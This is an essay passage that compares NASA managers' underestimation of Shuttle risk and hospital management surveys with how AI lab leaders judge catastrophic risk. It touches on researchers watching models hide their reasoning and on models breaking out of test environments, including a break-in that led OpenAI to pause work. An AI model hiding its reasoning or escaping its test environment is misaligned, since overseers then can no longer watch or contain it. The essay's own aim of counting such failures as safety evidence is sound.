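Responsibility for a decision gives people a reason to believe it was right. A manager who sets staffing levels is judging her own work when she answers a survey question about whether there are enough nurses. But responsibility can also make people more careful, because the person who approves a launch will get much of the blame if it fails. A manager may also be weighing consequences that an engineer or nurse doesn't have to consider, such as a cancelled mission or a closed ward.

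Identification and responsibility are hard to separate, because senior people usually have more of both. Researchers could try to separate them by surveying managers who have just joined from another organisation. If responsibility matters most, these managers should defend their own decisions but not the ones they inherited.

### Where AI labs are similar and where they differ

The closest match to Feynman's account is the complaint in November 2026 that executives at Anthropic and OpenAI had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Researchers who watch a model hide its reasoning are in much the same position as engineers who inspect eroded seals. The labs also face pressure to release products on schedule.

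AI lab executives could repeat NASA's O-ring mistake. When a model breaks out of a test and does little damage, they might take that as evidence that their safeguards work, even though nobody designed the model to break out. OpenAI did better than NASA in one respect, because it paused some work after the Hugging Face break-in, while NASA kept flying with seals it knew were eroding.

But the public estimates at Anthropic don't follow NASA's pattern. Evan Hubinger put the risk that AI kills everyone at more than 10%, and Dario Amodei has given a figure of 25% for a broader set of disasters. If Amodei differed from Hubinger as much as NASA's managers differed from the most worried engineers, he would put the risk that AI kills everyone at around 0.01%. Another Anthropic researcher has said that senior people there are more worried.

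The hospital surveys don't contradict that researcher, because managers were rating their own organisation, not the dangers of medicine. The equivalent question at a lab would be whether the company takes safety seriously, and an executive could answer yes while putting the risk of catastrophe at 25%. Lab leaders' public statements often fit that pattern.

Identifying with their company could even make a lab's leaders more worried about AI. Anthropic's founders set up the company largely because they thought AI was dangerous, so someone who identifies strongly with Anthropic has a reason to keep believing that, and also to believe that Anthropic is unusually careful. At NASA, by contrast, loyalty to the agency meant supporting the Shuttle.

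Many lab leaders trained as researchers, which makes them more like physician managers than hospital administrators. But the physician managers probably stayed close to their colleagues' views because they still treated patients, not because they had trained as doctors. If so, chief scientists such as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki should agree with their staff more than chief executives do, and chief executives who used to do research may not agree with their staff much more than those who never did. The July 2026 petition weakly supports this, since the labs' top scientists were more willing to sign it than their chief executives were.

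The biggest difference is that nobody can check a lab leader's estimate of extinction risk against a record of failures. Ullian could count 121 failed rockets, and the hospital researchers had patient records. If an executive puts the risk at 1% and a researcher puts it at 30%, another ten years without a catastrophe would support the executive's estimate only slightly, and not at all if the researcher expected the danger to come later.

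Labs could still count smaller failures, such as models escaping test environments, as Feynman did with the Shuttle's engines. Past counts would be a rougher guide for labs, because they replace their models every few months, while the Shuttle used the same basic engine for years. Each new model is more like a new rocket on its first few flights, when Feynman expected the most failures.
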